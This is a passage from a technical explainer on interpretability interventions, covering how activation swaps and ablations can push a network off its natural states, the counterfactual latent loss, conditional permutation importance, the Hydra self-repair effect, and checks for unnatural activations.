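| A, second state, with $h_1$ from A's first state | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
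| A, first state, with $h_1$ from A's second state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both mean-difference changes produce class A. The first does so entirely through $u_3$, which is zero in all four natural states, so an experimenter who looked only at the class would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the model's usual way of recognising A. In the second case, the score comes from $u_1$, which natural A states also use. The same intervention therefore activates the hidden pathway for one recipient but not for the other.

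The resample rows show that matching on the class doesn't prevent this. The donor and recipient are both in class A, and each $h_1$ value is natural, yet one swap activates $u_3$ and raises the score from 0.5 to 2. The opposite swap produces a natural state that belongs to class B, so a check for unnatural states would catch only the first swap.

An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes. They extend the example with a third class, C, whose score is $u_3 + c - 1$, where $c$ comes from the context. The score for A is now $u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3$, the score for B is always 0.25, and A wins a tie with B. After the mean-difference change to B's first state, the model answers A when $c$ is below 0.75 and C when it is above. In the natural states, the model can't answer C unless $c$ exceeds 1.25. So an experimenter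 who tested only contexts with small $c$ wouldn't see that the intervention had made the model more likely to answer C. Finding every such effect would require testing all possible contexts, which isn't feasible.

### Training a swap to stay closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to reduce divergence in DAS. Suppose a swap should produce an activation for a plural subject in the past tense. The experimenter averages natural activations from inputs with both properties to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$, then penalises the swapped activation $\hat{h}$ for differing from it:

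$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

A weight $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of this penalty relative to the usual loss, which rewards swaps that produce the intended answer. In a language model that judges whether a price falls within a given range, small values of $\varepsilon$ reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the swaps' success rate.

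They also tested the penalty on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions, 16 dimensions of noise and ten classes. Training on behaviour alone gave a distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions, while training on the penalty alone gave 0.007. Success rates were almost equal, at 99.7% and 99.9%. The penalty gave better results when they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training explained 73% of the variance in success on the new classes. But those runs mixed three training methods, so some of the correlation may come from other differences between the methods.

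Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they tested this version of the penalty only in narrow, simple settings, and that it reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. They have no general way to tell the two apart. The target is also an average, so it may be unnatural. In the table's network, the average of the two A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which scores zero and so doesn't count as A.

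The method has limited use for resample ablation because the experimenter has already chosen the component and has no directions to learn. Choosing donors that fit the recipient better can still reduce divergence.

### If almost every swap is off-distribution

The neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so a rule against unnatural states would exclude almost every ablation. Li and Janson therefore doubt that requiring natural states makes sense, and ask instead whether the replacement changes later computation.

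This agrees with Grant and colleagues' account of harmless divergence, but it also covers natural states that mislead the model, such as the one in the last row of the table.

Li and Janson are right that a low-probability state isn't enough reason to dismiss a result. But when a swap changes the output, the distance it moved the state helps show whether the change came from a mechanism the model normally uses. Even under near-determinism, some swaps can be worse than others, and an experimenter can compare how far different donors move the state.

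### The same problem with correlated inputs

Statisticians have debated a version of this question for input variables. Suppose a model predicts disease from height, weight and other measurements. Shuffling the height column can pair a height of 150 cm with a weight of 110 kg. If the training data contained few people with this combination, the loss partly measures how the model extrapolates. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this extrapolation bias.

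Conditional permutation avoids it by preserving the relationship between height and the other variables:

1. Fit a regression that predicts height from the other variables.
2. Subtract each person's predicted height from their actual height to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the people.
4. Add each person's new residual to their own predicted height.

For person $i$ with a residual from person $k$, the new value is

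$$\tilde{x}_i = \hat{\nu}(z_i) + [x_k - \hat{\nu}(z_k)]$$

where $x$ is height, $z$ is the other variables and $\hat{\nu}$ is the regression. Only the part of height that the other variables can't predict moves between people.

This keeps the altered people realistic and helps prevent false positives. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the measured importance of a variable with no extra information about the answer goes to zero if either the method for drawing replacement values is accurate or the model has correctly learned to ignore the variable.

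This method requires a separate regression for every variable and relies on stronger assumptions. The residuals must be independent of the other variables, as they are when all the variables are jointly normal. The regression is also practical only if the variables are related in a fairly simple way.

Marginal permutation measures how much a model depends on a feature $X_1$, while conditional permutation measures how much it depends on the part of $X_1$ that can't be predicted from another feature, $X_2$. Suppose a model outputs $X_1$, which has a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with $X_2$, and both are normally distributed. The average squared change in the output is 2 under marginal permutation and $2(1 - \rho^2)$ under conditional permutation. The second figure is 0.38 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.04 when it is 0.99, although the model uses only $X_1$ in both cases.

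The size of either measure should be interpreted with care. If the correct answer is $X_1$ plus noise, the best predictor that uses only $X_2$ has a mean squared error $1 - \rho^2$ higher than the best predictor that uses both variables, which is half the conditional measure. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore adjust conditional permutation to estimate the loss of the best predictor without the variable.

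Conditioning on everything else becomes useless when the other variables determine the one under test. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no variable is a function of the others, but activations often come close to violating this. An example from Grant and colleagues' appendix shows the consequence. A layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and decides by the sign of $y$. On every natural input $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so their contributions cancel. The recipient is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, for which $y = 1$, and the donor is $(3, 3, -1, -1)$. Replacing only $h_2$ gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$, which reverses the decision. A donor matched on $h_1$ would have the same $h_2$ as the recipient, so the swap would change nothing.

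$h_2$ looks decisive under marginal sampling but irrelevant under exact conditional sampling. The decision normally depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$, but it is correct only because $h_1$ and $h_2$ stay equal and cancel. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models, although the sparse autoencoder features described earlier come close to it.

Conditioning on only some of the other variables gives results between these extremes. In *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) sample replacement values from a model that divides the data into groups. Small groups preserve the relationships between variables but leave little variation to swap, so the test can miss variables that matter. Larger groups leave more variation but preserve the relationships less well, so the test may report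 variables that don't matter. An experimenter who matches donors on a predicate makes the same trade-off when deciding how narrow each class should be.

They also warn against conditioning on a common effect of two variables, because this creates an association between them even if neither influences the other. Matching donors on whether the model answered correctly would carry this risk, since correctness depends on both the component's activation and the right answer.

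### Self-repair after an ablation

A swap can also change which parts of the model contribute to its output. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that attention layers can compensate for one another, which they named the "Hydra effect". They detected it by comparing layers' direct and total effects in a 32-layer model on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets later layers respond.

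For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the ablation also withholds information from later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed.

The later layers' response was most predictable after ablations at layer 23, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in that response. For ablations past layer 13, the later layers made up for only part of the loss. If a layer normally adds 2 logits and later layers restore 70% of the loss, the score falls by only 0.6, so the measured effect is less than a third of the layer's normal contribution.

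McGrath and colleagues use a small model to distinguish two mechanisms that can hide a component's effect. The component normally outputs $x = u$, where $u$ is the input, and the final output is $y = x + f(x, u)$. In one version, $f = -x$, so later computation always erases the component's contribution. In the other, $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ when the experimenter sets $x$ to zero. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both versions.

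Whether self-repair is normal computation depends on which mechanism produces it. Erasure operates on every input. If a swap reduces $x$, there is less to erase, so the later layer responds as it always does. The second mechanism never operates on ordinary inputs, because $x$ always equals $u$ on them. It fits Grant and colleagues' definition of a hidden pathway, and an experimenter would be wrong to report it as part of the model's usual method.

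The measurements suggest that some of the compensation is normal computation. For ablations at layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from late MLPs erasing less than usual. For ablations at earlier layers, attention layers contributed a larger share. Those attention layers may respond only to the mismatch that the swap creates, or they may always contribute more when the answer is still weak in the residual stream.

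An experimenter could separate these possibilities by finding ordinary prompts on which the ablated layer contributes little. If the later layer contributes more on those prompts too, the compensation is probably part of the model's usual behaviour. If the later layer contributes more only after a swap, the compensation is more likely a product of the intervention.

It is unclear why models would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, and that this "natural dropout" encourages models to develop backups, but they stress that this is a conjecture. Li and Janson expect deliberate dropout to encourage redundancy because it trains a model to work without any particular component. They therefore warn that training a model with dropout to make ablations cleaner could also make it harder to interpret.

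### Checks for an unnatural state

Distance from natural activations is a useful first check, but it needs a baseline. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, two independent draws from a standard normal distribution are about 39 units apart. A large distance is therefore normal, and the experimenter has to compare swapped states with ordinary ones:

1. Run the model on many inputs from the reference set and store the residual stream just after the component's layer. Keep some of these states aside.
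2. Measure the distance from each state kept aside to the nearest stored state. These distances form the natural-to-natural baseline.
3. Measure the same distance for each swapped state, leaving the recipient's and donor's own states out of the stored set.
4. Compare the two sets of distances.

Step 3 leaves out the recipient. A swap changes only part of the recipient's state, so the original state would often be the nearest neighbour and would make the swapped state look more natural than it is.

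It is better to compare the swapped state with its nearest natural neighbour than with the average, which may be a state the model never produces. A few directions with very large activations can dominate the distance, so it helps to divide the activation along each direction by its natural standard deviation. The experimenter should also repeat the check at later layers, because swapping a single head's output may barely change the residual stream at first but still cause unusual activations later.

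Grant and colleagues describe an approximate test of whether the unnatural part of the change affects the output. The researcher fits a low-dimensional flat surface through the swapped state's nearest natural neighbours and moves the swapped state to the closest point on it. The part this removes is the divergence. The researcher then adds the divergence to a range of natural states and records the largest change in output. If that change is negligible, the divergence is probably harmless, at least for the contexts tested. A large change doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, since the surface may fit the natural states poorly.

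Hidden pathways are simpler to look for. The experimenter records which later neurons are active in the swapped runs but inactive on the stored inputs. Ordinary runs on new inputs will also activate a few such neurons, so this test also needs a baseline count from those runs. If the swapped runs activate many more, the experimenter can hold those neurons at their values from the recipient's ordinary run and measure how much of the loss gap disappears.

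Finally, the experimenter can repeat the ablation with closer matching. Suppose the experimenter claims that a head carries only the subject's number, but donors matched on number raise the loss. The experimenter can then match on tense and sentence template as well. If the swapped states move closer to the natural baseline and the loss gap disappears, the original gap may have come from a poor fit between donor and recipient. But the gap may also have disappeared because the head carries tense, which the closer match preserves.

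To help separate these explanations, the experimenter can compare donors from the first set that have the same number and tense. If the donors in such a group that produce more unnatural states also do more damage, a poor fit is the more likely cause, although the donors may still differ in properties the experimenter hasn't labelled. If the gap persists under the closer match and the swapped states are no further from natural ones than the baseline is, a poor fit becomes less likely, and the head probably carries something besides number, tense and template.
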